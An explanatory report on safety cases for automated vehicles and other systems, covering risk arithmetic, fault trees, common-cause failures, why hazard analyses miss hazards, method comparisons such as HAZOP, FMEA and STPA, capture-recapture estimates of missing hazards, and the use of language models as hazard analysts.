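# Missing Hazards and Double-Counted Dependencies in Safety Cases for New Automated Systems

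## What is a safety case, and how does it add up risk?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. These disasters led to calls for operators to argue explicitly that their plants were safe. The rail, nuclear power, aviation, medical, oil and gas, and defence industries use safety cases today, as do developers of automated vehicles.

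Some safety cases include an estimate of total risk, such as the number of harmful events per hour of operation. This estimate is correct only if the list of hazards is complete and the analyst has counted each link between failures exactly once. Checking the arithmetic will not show whether either condition holds.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote model safety arguments for the British defence laboratory Dstl, describe the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is an assertion about a property of the system, for instance that a shuttle stops for pedestrians. Evidence is factual material, such as test results or design analyses. The argument is the reasoning that must explain why the evidence supports the claim. A claim asserted without justification counts as an assumption.

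The top claim in a safety case, usually some version of "the system is adequately safe", is too vague to test. Engineers therefore split it into narrower claims and keep splitting until each one can rest on a piece of evidence. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical pattern. Its top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. This divides into two claims, one about operation inside the conditions the designers planned for and one about operation outside them. The first rests on a further claim that the designers have sufficiently mitigated all the hazardous scenarios, which in practice means all those that someone has listed.

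Most safety arguments are inductive, meaning the evidence makes the claim likely without proving it. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin described such arguments in the 1950s, and his model includes rebuttals, the circumstances in which the claim would not hold. Bloomfield and colleagues use the related idea of a "defeater", a reason to doubt a claim, and ask authors to write defeaters into the case and answer them. Their first example of a source of doubt is a case that leaves certain hazards untreated.

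Several bodies now ask for safety cases for automated vehicles, or something similar. On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, which centre on a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Reports conflict on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said in roughly one month, but a UN official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected January 2027. The forum passed identical rules under two treaties with different members, which may explain the different dates. In the European Union, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is in force and requires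 approval authorities to check the manufacturer's "safety argumentation". An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), begins to lift the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year, first for automated valet parking. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its standard and leaves much of the detail to secondary rules. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is organised around a safety case.

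### Hazards, scenarios and safeguards

A hazard is a state or behaviour of the system, such as a shuttle braking too late, that can lead to harm in some circumstances. Late braking hurts nobody on an empty road, so the analyst also has to describe how harm would come about. An accident scenario is one sequence of events from a starting event, through failed safeguards, to harm. The same hazard can appear in many scenarios. In one, a cyclist falls in front of the shuttle, the main brake and the backup brake both fail to respond, and the shuttle hits the cyclist.

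A safeguard is anything the analyst credits with stopping a scenario before it causes harm, such as a backup brake, a program that monitors the driving software, or a remote operator who can order a stop. How much a safeguard lowers the calculated risk depends on how reliable the analyst assumes it is.

The operating domain, which the industry calls the "operational design domain", is the set of places, conditions and traffic in which an automated system is meant to work. The EU regulation of 2022 lists conditions that a vehicle must be able to recognise, including rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings and type of road. Any risk figure applies to only one operating domain, so a figure for dry streets in daylight does not apply to the same streets under snow.

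When the vehicle reaches the edge of its operating domain, or can no longer continue its trip, it has to enter a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. But stopping can itself be a hazard. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, describe two incidents in San Francisco in 2022, both inside the vehicles' operating domain. In June, more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped in the middle of a street and blocked it for a couple of hours, until employees moved them by hand. In September, one stopped on streetcar tracks and delayed 140 passengers for seven minutes. Nobody was hurt, but a stopped vehicle that blocked an ambulance could cause harm, so an analyst who ends every scenario at "the vehicle stops" will miss some hazards.

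Engineers have several methods for drawing up the list of hazards, and three of them appear constantly in this field.

- HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry: a team goes through a design piece by piece and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "late" to each flow, signal or action. For each deviation the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what stands in the way.
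- In FMEA, failure mode and effects analysis, engineers start from the parts and list the ways in which each part can fail. They then trace each failure upwards to its effect on the whole system.
- In STPA, system-theoretic process analysis, analysts model the system as controllers, human or machine, that send commands and receive feedback. They look for situations in which a command would be dangerous if it came, failed to come, came at the wrong moment or lasted the wrong length of time, and so they can find hazards in which no part has broken.

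Hazards that arise without a broken part matter a good deal in automated driving. The EU regulation covers them under "operational safety", separately from hazards caused by malfunctions, and gives examples such as a missed detection, fog, or foreseeable misuse by a passenger. It names FMEA and STPA among the methods a manufacturer may use, and calls for analysis in both directions, from possible hazards down to the design and from the design up to possible hazards. No combination of these methods can prove that a list of hazards is complete, because each depends on what its users think to ask.

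### The arithmetic

An invented example is a driverless shuttle that carries passengers around a town centre. Its developer has identified three accident scenarios and estimated how often each would end in harm.

| Accident scenario | Harmful events per hour |
|---|---|
| 1. The shuttle pulls out in front of a vehicle that it has not detected | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2. The shuttle moves off while a passenger is still boarding | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
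| 3. An obstacle calls for an emergency stop, and both the main and the backup brake fail | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| **Total** | **8 × 10⁻⁷** |

The notation 10⁻⁷ means one in ten million, so the developer expects eight harmful events in ten million hours of driving, or one in every 1.25 million hours. A fleet of 100 shuttles, each driving 5,000 hours a year, would drive 500,000 hours a year in total and have a harmful event about once every two and a half years.

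To get the total, the developer adds frequencies across scenarios:

total = f₁ + f₂ + f₃ = (4 + 3 + 1) × 10⁻⁷ = 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

The developer can add the frequencies because average counts add. If ten million hours bring, on average, four events of one kind, three of another and one of a third, they bring eight events on average in total. This holds even if the scenarios influence each other, as long as each frequency is right and no event belongs to two rows, since the developer would then count it twice.

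The third row has a calculation of its own behind it. An obstacle calls for an emergency stop once in every ten hours of driving, a demand rate of 0.1 per hour. The main brake fails once in 1,000 demands, and so does the backup. Within a scenario the developer multiplies, taking the demand rate and then the failure probability of each safeguard in turn:

f₃ = 0.1 per hour × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

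With no brakes, the shuttle would hit something once every ten hours. The main brake reduces that to once every 10,000 hours, and adding the backup reduces it to once every ten million hours. The demand rate is measured per hour and the other two terms are probabilities with no unit, so the result is also a frequency and can be added to the other rows.

Real systems have more parts than this, so engineers use a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event down into the combinations of failures that cause it. The unwanted event sits at the top. Below it, an AND gate joins causes that must all be present, and an OR gate joins causes when any one is enough. For the third scenario, the top event is "the shuttle does not brake for the obstacle", and an AND gate connects it to "main brake fails" and "backup brake fails". Suppose each brake can fail because its sensor misses the obstacle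 or because its actuator, the device that applies the brake, jams. An OR gate joins those two causes under each brake.

The analyst reads the minimal cut sets off the tree. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the unwanted event, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed. This tree has four, because either fault in the main brake can pair with either fault in the backup. A missed obstacle at the main sensor together with two jammed actuators would also cause the collision, but that combination is not minimal, because the two jammed actuators are enough on their own.

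The same two rules apply inside the tree. Say that each sensor misses 6 obstacles in 10,000 and each actuator jams on 4 demands in 10,000, which together make up the 1 in 1,000 for each brake. The analyst multiplies within a cut set and adds across cut sets:

| Minimal cut set | Probability per demand |
|---|---|
| Both sensors miss the obstacle | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Main sensor misses it, backup actuator jams | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
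| Main actuator jams, backup sensor misses it | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Both actuators jam | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| **Total** | **10 × 10⁻⁷, or one in a million** |

That is one in a million, the same as 1/1,000 × 1/1,000. Adding probabilities slightly overstates the answer, because it double-counts the rare cases in which two cut sets occur together. With numbers this small, the overlap is negligible and engineers usually ignore it.

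### What the arithmetic assumes

The sum gives the total risk only if the list of scenarios is complete. A scenario that nobody thought of counts as zero. Because frequencies cannot be negative, a missing row always makes the total too low, and more careful work on the three rows already in the table does not correct the omission.

The multiplication assumes that the analyst has modelled dependence correctly. The general rule for two safeguards is:

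P(both fail) = P(main fails) × P(backup fails, given that the main has failed)

The shuttle's developer used 1/1,000 for the last term, which is the fraction of all demands on which the backup brake fails. That is right only if the two brakes are independent, meaning that a failure of the main brake doesn't change the probability that the backup fails. If the brakes shared a power supply, they would not be independent, because losing it would disable both at once. Engineers call such an event a common-cause failure. If the analyst included it in the fault tree, it would appear as a fifth minimal cut set with a single member. The total risk comes out too low if an analyst leaves out a shared cause, and too high if the analyst enters the same one in two places.

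The developer has to calculate the pair's failure rate by multiplication because measuring it directly would take too long. A test team can check a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with a few thousand emergency stops. At a rate of one in a million, the team should expect to need a million demands to see the pair fail once. The fleet of 100 shuttles meets 50,000 demands a year, so that would take twenty years. The developer has instead measured the two individual failure rates and inferred the combined rate, and that inference is only as sound as the claim that the two fail independently.

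A risk total means little without a limit to compare it with. The EU regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operating domain. Manufacturers must avoid unreasonable risk both for the system overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Checking each scenario prevents a developer from offsetting high risk in one with low risk in others, but it misses any scenario that is not on the list. The overall check might catch a missing scenario if the validation includes enough driving on real roads for that scenario to occur.

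### Safety cases without a sum

Many safety cases contain no total of this kind. Hawkins illustrates his method with an insulin infusion pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, meaning that the makers have reduced the risk from every hazard as low as reasonably practicable. The three supporting claims are that the makers have adequately addressed the risks of low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Those are the hazards in the hazard log, the running list that engineers keep during development. None of the claims at this level includes a frequency that could be added to a total.

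The argument still depends on both assumptions. Having dealt with each hazard in the log means the pump is safe only if the log is complete, just as the shuttle's total is correct only if its table is complete. Branches of the argument are dependent when they rely on the same thing. Suppose a single flow sensor protected patients against both too much insulin and too little. The claims about low and high blood sugar would sit in separate boxes on the diagram, each with its own evidence, but one faulty sensor would undermine both.

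The new UN rules lean towards this kind of case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a note by the law firm Sidley, points out that the draft called for an evidence-based argument and did not set a single performance threshold. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the drafting group's co-chair explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This is reasonable, since no fixed set of tests could cover everything that happens on a public road. But it means an assessor has to judge whether an argument is good enough, and the tools for that are immature. Bloomfield and colleagues call the calculation of confidence in a claim "very much a research topic". They write that in many situations engineers work through the doubts until they judge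 that none is still significant, then describe their confidence with a word such as "adequate".

The better guidance at least makes developers state their assumptions. Hawkins separates the risk argument, which covers how the design controls each hazard, from the confidence argument, which gives the reasons for believing the risk argument. He finds that when the two are mixed, the result is often long and rambling, and its core is hard to find. Hawkins and colleagues attach a confidence argument to the list of hazardous scenarios, so the developer has to defend the claim that the list is complete and correct. They also assume that engineers look for common-cause failures at every level of the design during development. The shuttle's developer would need both the confidence argument and the search for common-cause failures, since the numbers in the table provide neither.

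A safety case can look thorough and be close to useless. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for Nimrod XV230, an aircraft it lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case was riddled with errors and "missed the key dangers". He concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if the safety case had been prepared with proper skill, care and attention. Nancy Leveson, an engineer and a long-standing critic of safety cases, puts part of the blame on the format, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Hawkins builds his method around this criticism. After each step of the argument, the people writing the safety case have to look for reasons why the claim they have just written might be false.

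## How do hazards get left off the list, and how many are missed?

The developer of the invented shuttle listed three accident scenarios. The list could be missing a fourth even if every engineer worked carefully, because each method directs attention to some kinds of hazard and away from others, and each analysis stops at a boundary that somebody chose. Researchers measure omissions by having two teams analyse the same system, or by analysing it with two methods, and comparing the lists. The lists often differ a good deal, but comparing them cannot reveal a hazard that is missing from both.

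### Hazards in which nothing breaks

ISO 26262, the established safety standard for vehicle electronics, deals with malfunctions. An engineer who follows it lists a system's functions, asks how each one could fail, and considers each failure in different driving situations. This works well for an electronic steering lock, which is usually dangerous only when something has broken, but less well for automated driving, where the software can do exactly what its designers wrote and still drive dangerously.

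The International Organization for Standardization published a second standard, ISO 21448, for hazards of this kind (ISO, 2022). One of its examples is an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. Neither the camera nor the brakes have failed, but the system has a functional insufficiency, which is the standard's term for a weakness in a system's specification or performance. The circumstance that exposes the weakness is a triggering condition. An analyst who considers only how the camera, processor and brakes can fail has no reason to list this event.

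Gaps in a specification are particularly hard to catch. ISO gives the example of an uncommon road sign that the specification leaves out, so the vehicle cannot respond to it properly. If the analyst works through the same specification function by function, the sign will be missing from the hazard list too. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), ISO 26262 generally does not cover incomplete requirements or technical limitations.

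Misuse can also create a hazard without a fault. For example, a driver might switch on a highway function in a city, where the vehicle does not react to a stop sign. In *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development*, Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues (2020) reviewed published methods and found that most cover only malfunctions. They conclude that an analysis limited to malfunctions misses both performance limits and foreseeable misuse.

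### Sound parts that interact

Two functions can each work correctly and still be dangerous together. ISO gives the example of a parking brake that engages while the automated driving function is active. The brake team sees the brake hold when commanded, and the driving team sees the vehicle follow a sensible path, so neither team has a fault to report.

The usual procedure makes this kind of omission easier. Graubohm and colleagues explain that when engineers look for hazards from malfunctions in one system under ISO 26262, they presume that every other sufficiently independent system is working correctly. Without some such presumption the analysis would never end, but it means that nobody looks for hazards arising from two systems at once unless the developer assigns someone to do it.

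People are part of these interactions. ISO describes mode confusion, in which a driver believes that a function is on when it is off. It also describes a highway assistant that needs the driver to watch the road and uses a camera to check. Harm occurs only if the assistant steers wrongly while the driver is not paying attention and the camera fails to detect this. A team that studies only the assistant may assume that the driver will catch the steering error, and a team that studies only the camera may see no danger in a failure to detect inattention.

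Process plants have the same problem. MacGregor's *Results Matter* compared two methods of hazard analysis at three oil and gas facilities. Some review teams had considered the failure of each pump and valve separately and wrongly assumed that this covered a power cut or a loss of compressed air to the instruments, either of which can disable several pumps or valves at once.

### Where the analysis stops

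An analyst can only examine conditions that appear in the description of the operating domain, and so can miss hazards if that description is too narrow. ISO's definition of the domain also includes the state of the vehicle, such as its speed and what its sensors can perceive. Suppose the shuttle's operating domain lists the town-centre streets, rain, darkness and pedestrians, but nobody mentions the Saturday market, when stalls narrow the road and shoppers walk in it. The team would apply every guide word to an ordinary street. The table would have no row for the market, and the shuttle might be unable to recognise that it had left the conditions its designers planned for.

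Some hazards are missed because the analysis leaves out a phase of operation. According to the consultancy Process Improvement Institute, this is the most common reason HAZOP teams miss accident scenarios: they study a plant in steady running and skip start-up, shutdown and maintenance. The firm claims to have found this gap in more than 80% of the thousands of HAZOPs it has audited. It gives no data and leads HAZOPs commercially, so the percentage deserves little weight. The explanation is plausible, though, and also applies to vehicles, since a shuttle doesn't only drive its route but is also charged, towed, given new software and restarted after a remote stop.

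At MacGregor's third facility, a unit that cracks heavy oil, the boundary of the original HAZOP excluded equipment such as steam turbines, chemical injection packages and the machinery for handling coke. A later review included them, which added 1.9 days of meetings, and listed 425 more causes of trouble and 29 recommendations. One recommendation concerned a safety shower that workers might be unable to reach safely after a chemical spill beside it.

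For automated vehicles, the most consequential boundary may be the one around a single vehicle. ISO 21448 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour "at the vehicle level". That definition works for a swerve, but it works badly when fifty shuttles lose their data connection in the same minute, each stops as its designers intended, and together they close the road to a hospital. The robotaxis that stopped together in San Francisco in 2022 blocked a street in a similar way. A faulty software update sent to the whole fleet, or a control room with more calls for help than operators, would also be easy to miss in a table of single-vehicle behaviour. The standard covers remote assistance and communication with a back office where these can affect the vehicle's decisions, so it doesn't exclude such hazards, but analysts have to draw the boundary widely enough to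 include the control room and the network.

### Analysts who expect a safe answer

Leveson criticizes safety cases because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. Her criticism also applies to the meeting in which a team lists hazards. Suppose the shuttle's engineers are confident that a remote operator can always order a stop. They end scenario after scenario at "operator intervenes", without asking what happens if the operator stops the shuttle on tram tracks.

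MacGregor describes similar behaviour. HAZOP teams assumed that locked valves were in the positions shown on the drawings. He suggests that operators who knew otherwise may have kept quiet because they were unsure, or because they thought another safeguard would prevent harm. Teams also tended to leave a topic once they had found one danger in it. For example, they noted excess pressure in a vessel but overlooked overheating. These are one engineer's explanations of gaps he found afterwards. None of the experiments described below isolates confirmation-seeking or measures how many hazards it causes teams to miss.

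Fatigue may add to the problem. At MacGregor's first facility, the HAZOP team listed about as many causes as the comparison method for the first two parts of the plant, but only 39% and 20% as many for the last two. He attributes this to tiredness, lack of time, or both. There was no such decline at the second facility.

An analysis can also become too large to review carefully. Graubohm and colleagues cite a project on an unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder. Its engineers followed ISO 26262 closely and generated more than 21,000 potentially hazardous scenarios, despite the vehicle's limited use. Many were repeats, because the procedure creates a separate scenario for each cause of the same event. For example, an inaccurate map position, a badly planned path and a faulty steering signal can all send a vehicle into the oncoming lane.

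They propose starting with what an observer outside the vehicle would see. For each traffic situation, engineers write down the desired behaviour and then consider six main departures from it: acceleration, braking and a change of direction can each be missing when required or present when improper. With invented numbers, 200 malfunctions in 100 situations would give 20,000 combinations to review, while six departures in the same situations would give 600. The approach can also find a dangerous movement that no single malfunction explains. However, it covers only the situations engineers list, so it would not help with the shuttle at a market, a situation nobody had listed.

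### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 organises the search by sorting scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developer knows of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The shuttle could have scenarios in all four.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known to the developer** | A passenger waits at a marked stop in daylight | The shuttle pulls out in front of a vehicle it has not detected |
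| **Unknown to the developer** | A carnival float blocks the street, and the shuttle would wait behind it | A mirror on a market stall makes the shuttle see an open road |

Work on the system moves scenarios between areas. If a test driver notices the mirror, that scenario becomes known. If engineers then change the software so that the shuttle slows down, it becomes known and not hazardous. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, describes the goal of the standard as making the set of unknown hazardous scenarios as small as possible. ("SOTIF" stands for "safety of the intended functionality", the standard's subject.)

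Developers have to evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough (*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, 2024). Such a test might require a set number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour. The developer doesn't have to name the scenarios in advance, since enough driving will bring up whichever ones are common on the roads used for the test.

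Testing is likely to miss rare scenarios. Suppose a scenario occurs once in 100,000 hours on average. A 10,000-hour test has about a 90% chance of never encountering it, while the fleet of 100 shuttles, driving 500,000 hours a year, would encounter it about five times in the first year. This is a reason to monitor vehicles once they are in operation, which the standard requires, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025).

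*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios* points out that the size of an area in this scheme represents a number of scenarios and does not directly measure risk. A developer could discover 500 new scenarios and barely reduce the danger if each one occurs once a century. A single undiscovered scenario that occurs every week would matter far more. Nearly all the experiments on hazard lists also count items, and the share of hazards found is different from the completeness factor, which is the share of the true total risk that an analysis has captured.

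### What happens when two methods meet the same system

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, studied a forward collision avoidance system, which warns a driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher first analysed the system with STPA. A second, with long experience of FMEA, then applied that method without reviewing the earlier results. STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21.

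The two methods found similar numbers of hazards, but many of the hazards were different. The paper's text gives 13 shared hazards, 9 found only by STPA and 8 found only by FMEA. But its item-by-item comparison matches 11 STPA hazards to 13 FMEA entries, because two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA entries. That leaves 11 hazards found only by STPA and 8 found only by FMEA. On this count there were 30 distinct hazards, of which STPA found 22 and FMEA found 19, so either method alone would have missed roughly a third of them.

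Each method had only one analyst, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the methods and how much from the analysts. Neither list contained any hazards classed as human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this may be because the system involves little human input. But the system warns a driver and waits for a reaction, so it seems at least as likely that both analyses missed such hazards.

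*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) separated the effects of people and methods a little better. Three groups of seven students analysed the same three systems, a train door controller, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used fault tree analysis on one system, FMEA on another and STPA on the third. The groups rotated so that each method was used once on every system, which produced nine reports. The students had two hours per task and counted software safety requirements, the rules that the software must obey to avoid danger, rather than hazards.

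| Method | Mean "recall" | Mean share of requirement types covered | Mean time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 0.231 | 0.400 | 88 |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.633 | 94 |
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.700 | 116 |

The 44% in the first column is STPA's share of the requirements that the three methods reported, not of everything there was to find. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided each method's count by the total for all three, which is why the three means add up to exactly 1. That total leaves out any requirement that every group missed. The coverage column has the same limit, because its total includes only the types of requirement that the three methods addressed between them. Even the STPA reports lacked, on average, 30% of those types.

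The ranking favours STPA, and the differences in recall were statistically significant. The paper describes the other two methods as more efficient because they took less time, although STPA also had the highest recall per minute. But nine reports by students with little safety experience are weak evidence for a general ranking. Much of the other evidence for STPA comes from people who developed it. Sulaman and colleagues cite an analysis of an air traffic procedure, co-written by Leveson, that found 19 safety requirements missing from both official documents. The analysis shows that STPA can add requirements, but a fresh team using an older method might also have added some.

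MacGregor's comparison has the same problem to a greater degree, because he promotes the method that performed better, Process Flow Failure Modes (PFFM). Before the meeting, a facilitator follows the flow through the plant, imagines each component failing or each operator making an error, and fills in the causes for the team to review. At all three facilities, a HAZOP team had already completed its study, and the person who prepared the initial PFFM worksheets did not look at the HAZOP results.

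| Facility | Causes in the HAZOP | Causes in PFFM |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy oil facility | 58 | 93 |
| Natural gas well | 67 | 119 |
| Delayed coking unit | 688 | 1,470 |

The first two rows exclude duplicates, while the third counts all entries. The entries are causes rather than hazards, and several causes can lead to the same accident. At the first two sites, PFFM consisted only of the prepared worksheets, and no team removed entries that made no sense. Only the coking unit had two complete reviews. After MacGregor removed the causes that both had listed, 95 remained in the HAZOP and 1,024 in PFFM. At least some of the extra PFFM entries were worth listing, because the PFFM team attached 111 recommendations to them, compared with the 27 that the HAZOP team had attached to its own.

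PFFM did better, but its worksheets also missed causes that the HAZOP teams found. At the oil facility they lacked five, concerning equipment position, maintenance and how often workers clean the pipeline, which only people who worked there could have known about. At the gas well they lacked forest fires and hail. MacGregor estimates that one facilitator's HAZOPs could miss more than 32 potentially serious causes in a year, but two of the factors in that calculation are his own guesses of 10%, so the result should not count as a measurement.

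Comparing two lists shows only how each measures up against the other. Two controlled experiments on software specifications came closer to an absolute score by using a benchmark specification. In one experiment 18 students, and in the other 82 professionals, looked for events that could occur while someone used the software, such as a payment failing halfway through. Some used an approach based on HAZOP guide words, and others read the text without a set method. In both experiments the guide words improved the results but slowed the reviewers down. Even so, mean completeness ranged from 0.15 to 0.26. Events in software use cases are not hazards, and missing one may have no effect on safety, so these figures do not transfer to a shuttle. But the professionals did miss most of the events, and the experimenters had some independent way of checking what the list should contain.

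One optimistic estimate comes from Process Improvement Institute, which reports repeating HAZOPs at "several sites" with different but equally expert teams. The findings reportedly overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. The account is undated and omits the number of sites and scenarios and who decided which scenarios matched. It is also an unpublished claim by a firm about its own service. The figures may still be roughly right for experienced teams working on familiar plant with good drawings, conditions very different from those of a new driverless vehicle.

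### Estimating the hazards that both teams missed

Biologists use the capture-recapture method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, tag and release them, and later make a second catch. If half of the second catch is tagged, the first catch was probably about half of the population. The same method can be used to estimate the total number of hazards, with the first team's list as the tagged fish and the second team's list as the second catch.

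Let N be the unknown number of hazards. The first team finds n₁ of them, the second finds n₂, and m hazards appear on both lists. The first team has found a fraction n₁/N of everything. If the second team's list is a fair sample of all hazards, the same fraction of it should already be on the first list:

m / n₂ = n₁ / N, and therefore N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If two teams find 20 and 30 hazards and share 15, the estimated total is 20 × 30 / 15 = 40. Together they have found 35, so about five are still missing.

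In *Measuring Hazard Identification*, Caseley, Guerra and Froome applied the formula to a real procurement. Two companies were competing for a British Ministry of Defence contract for equipment mounted on a mobile land platform. Both worked from the same user requirement and safety standard, and they spent 344 and 350 hours on early safety tasks. Independent safety auditors compared the two hazard logs halfway through the assessment phase and again at the end. A different auditor did the second comparison, without seeing the first result.

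| | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1's hazards | 45 | 40 |
| Company 2's hazards | 33 | 41 |
| Hazards on both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards found in all | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |

By the end, the formula suggests that less than one hazard remained unfound and that each company had found 85% to 88% of the total. The midpoint figures are less reassuring. One company had missed excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation, neither of them exotic. (These midpoint counts leave out some optional enhancements that the customer later dropped.)

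The estimated total fell from 67.5 to 46.9 hazards between the two comparisons, so it cannot support the claim that fewer than one hazard is left. Caseley and colleagues attribute the better agreement to a maturing process, which may be part of the reason, but the auditors also had to decide which entries described the same hazard. One company wrote "human error" where the other had three entries on stress, training and manuals. An auditor who treats these as one match gets a different estimate from one who leaves them unmatched.

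Even with perfect matching, the formula assumes that the two teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Real hazards vary. Suppose that 100 exist, of which 30 are obvious and 70 are obscure. Each team has a 90% chance of finding any obvious hazard and a 10% chance of finding any obscure one, and the teams never communicate. On average, the results would be:

| | Obvious | Obscure | All |
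|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards that exist | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Found by each team | 27 | 7 | 34 |
| Found by both teams | 24.3 | 0.7 | 25 |
| Found by at least one team | 29.7 | 13.3 | 43 |
| Found by neither | 0.3 | 56.7 | 57 |

The formula gives an estimated total of 34 × 34 / 25, or about 46 hazards. The teams found 43 between them, so they would conclude that about three were missing, when 57 were. Each team would also believe that it had found 74% of the total (25/34), when it had found 34%. The overlap is high because both teams found the obvious hazards, and a high overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many hazards remain.

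This error has a definite direction. If two equally able teams work separately, and p is the chance that either finds a particular hazard, the expected values give:

estimated N = true N × (average of p)² / (average of p²)

The average of the squares is never smaller than the square of the average, and the two are equal only if p is the same for every hazard, so any mixture of easy and hard hazards lowers the estimate. In the example, the average of p is 0.34 and the average of p² is 0.25, so the estimate is 0.34²/0.25, or 46%, of the true number. Shared training, checklists and conversations between the teams lower it further by increasing the overlap. Caseley's two companies used HAZOP, checklists and experience of similar projects, so 46.9 is better treated as a lower bound.

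The estimate can also be too high if teams look in different places. The counts from the collision avoidance study give an estimate of 22 × 19 / 11 = 38 hazards, eight more than the two methods found together. If STPA and FMEA tend to find different kinds of hazard, their lists will overlap less than those of independent teams would, and 38 could be too high. But some hazards are easier to find than others, which lowers the estimate, and two lists aren't enough to tell which effect is larger.

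A third team provides a rough check on the estimate. In the example with 100 hazards, it would find about six that the first two teams had missed, while the formula estimates that they missed only about three. If a new team keeps adding hazards to a list estimated to be nearly complete, the estimate is wrong. If it adds none, the developer learns less, because all three teams may have missed the same hazards.

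Caseley and colleagues also report older studies by Suokas that compared hazard lists with accident records. HAZOP had identified 71% of the hazards in the accident reports. Using accident records avoids the circularity of comparing one list with another, but a new system has no such record yet, and even decades of accidents may not reveal every hazard. In one of Suokas's cases, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards, so a developer cannot rely on seniority alone.

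A team can find a hazard and still misjudge it. The two companies in the defence study agreed on the severity of only 23 of the 35 hazards that both had identified. For two hazards, one company's rating was "negligible" and the other's was "catastrophic". Differences between the designs, however, explained most of the disagreements. Some risks of NASA's Space Shuttle were also listed but misjudged.

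### Do language models add hazards?

Because a second team is expensive, developers have begun to try language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as extra analysts. A model is cheap to run repeatedly and can apply every guide word to every part of a design, which could help reduce the omissions MacGregor attributes to tired or hurried teams. It is harder to test whether a model helps find hazards that experienced people do not think of.

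*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool in which language models carry out parts of an STPA. They report high accuracy on real STPA models built by engineers and researchers. *SAFARI* (2026) evaluates several leading models on real hazard analyses from the car industry. The models have to formulate hazardous events and rate each event's severity, exposure and controllability.

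If a model lists the same hazards as an existing analysis, it can reproduce what engineers already found. To the extent that a test scores models on this agreement, it would count as an error any real hazard that the engineers had missed, unless an expert examined and accepted it.

*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), a paper on medical devices, warns that models may miss rare or indirect scenarios, list duplicate hazards, and describe failures too generically. It gives these problems as a reason for expert review but does not measure how often they occur. A developer who gave each duplicate its own row and frequency would count the same risk twice.

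Some evidence on whether AI models repeat one another comes from outside safety engineering. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with experts reviewing research on microbes and cancer. When asked for a paper's limitations, the models tended to name similar ones, while the experts generally gave different and complementary answers. Each model also tended to combine points that several experts had raised separately. If hazard analysis works the same way, adding one model to a human team could be useful, but a second model would add less than a second group of people. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

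Similar answers would also make a capture-recapture estimate unreliable. Suppose two models each list 34 hazards and share 33. The formula gives 34 × 34 / 33, or about 35, which suggests the list is nearly complete. The formula would give the same result if both models had learned the same obvious hazards from the same published analyses and missed everything else.

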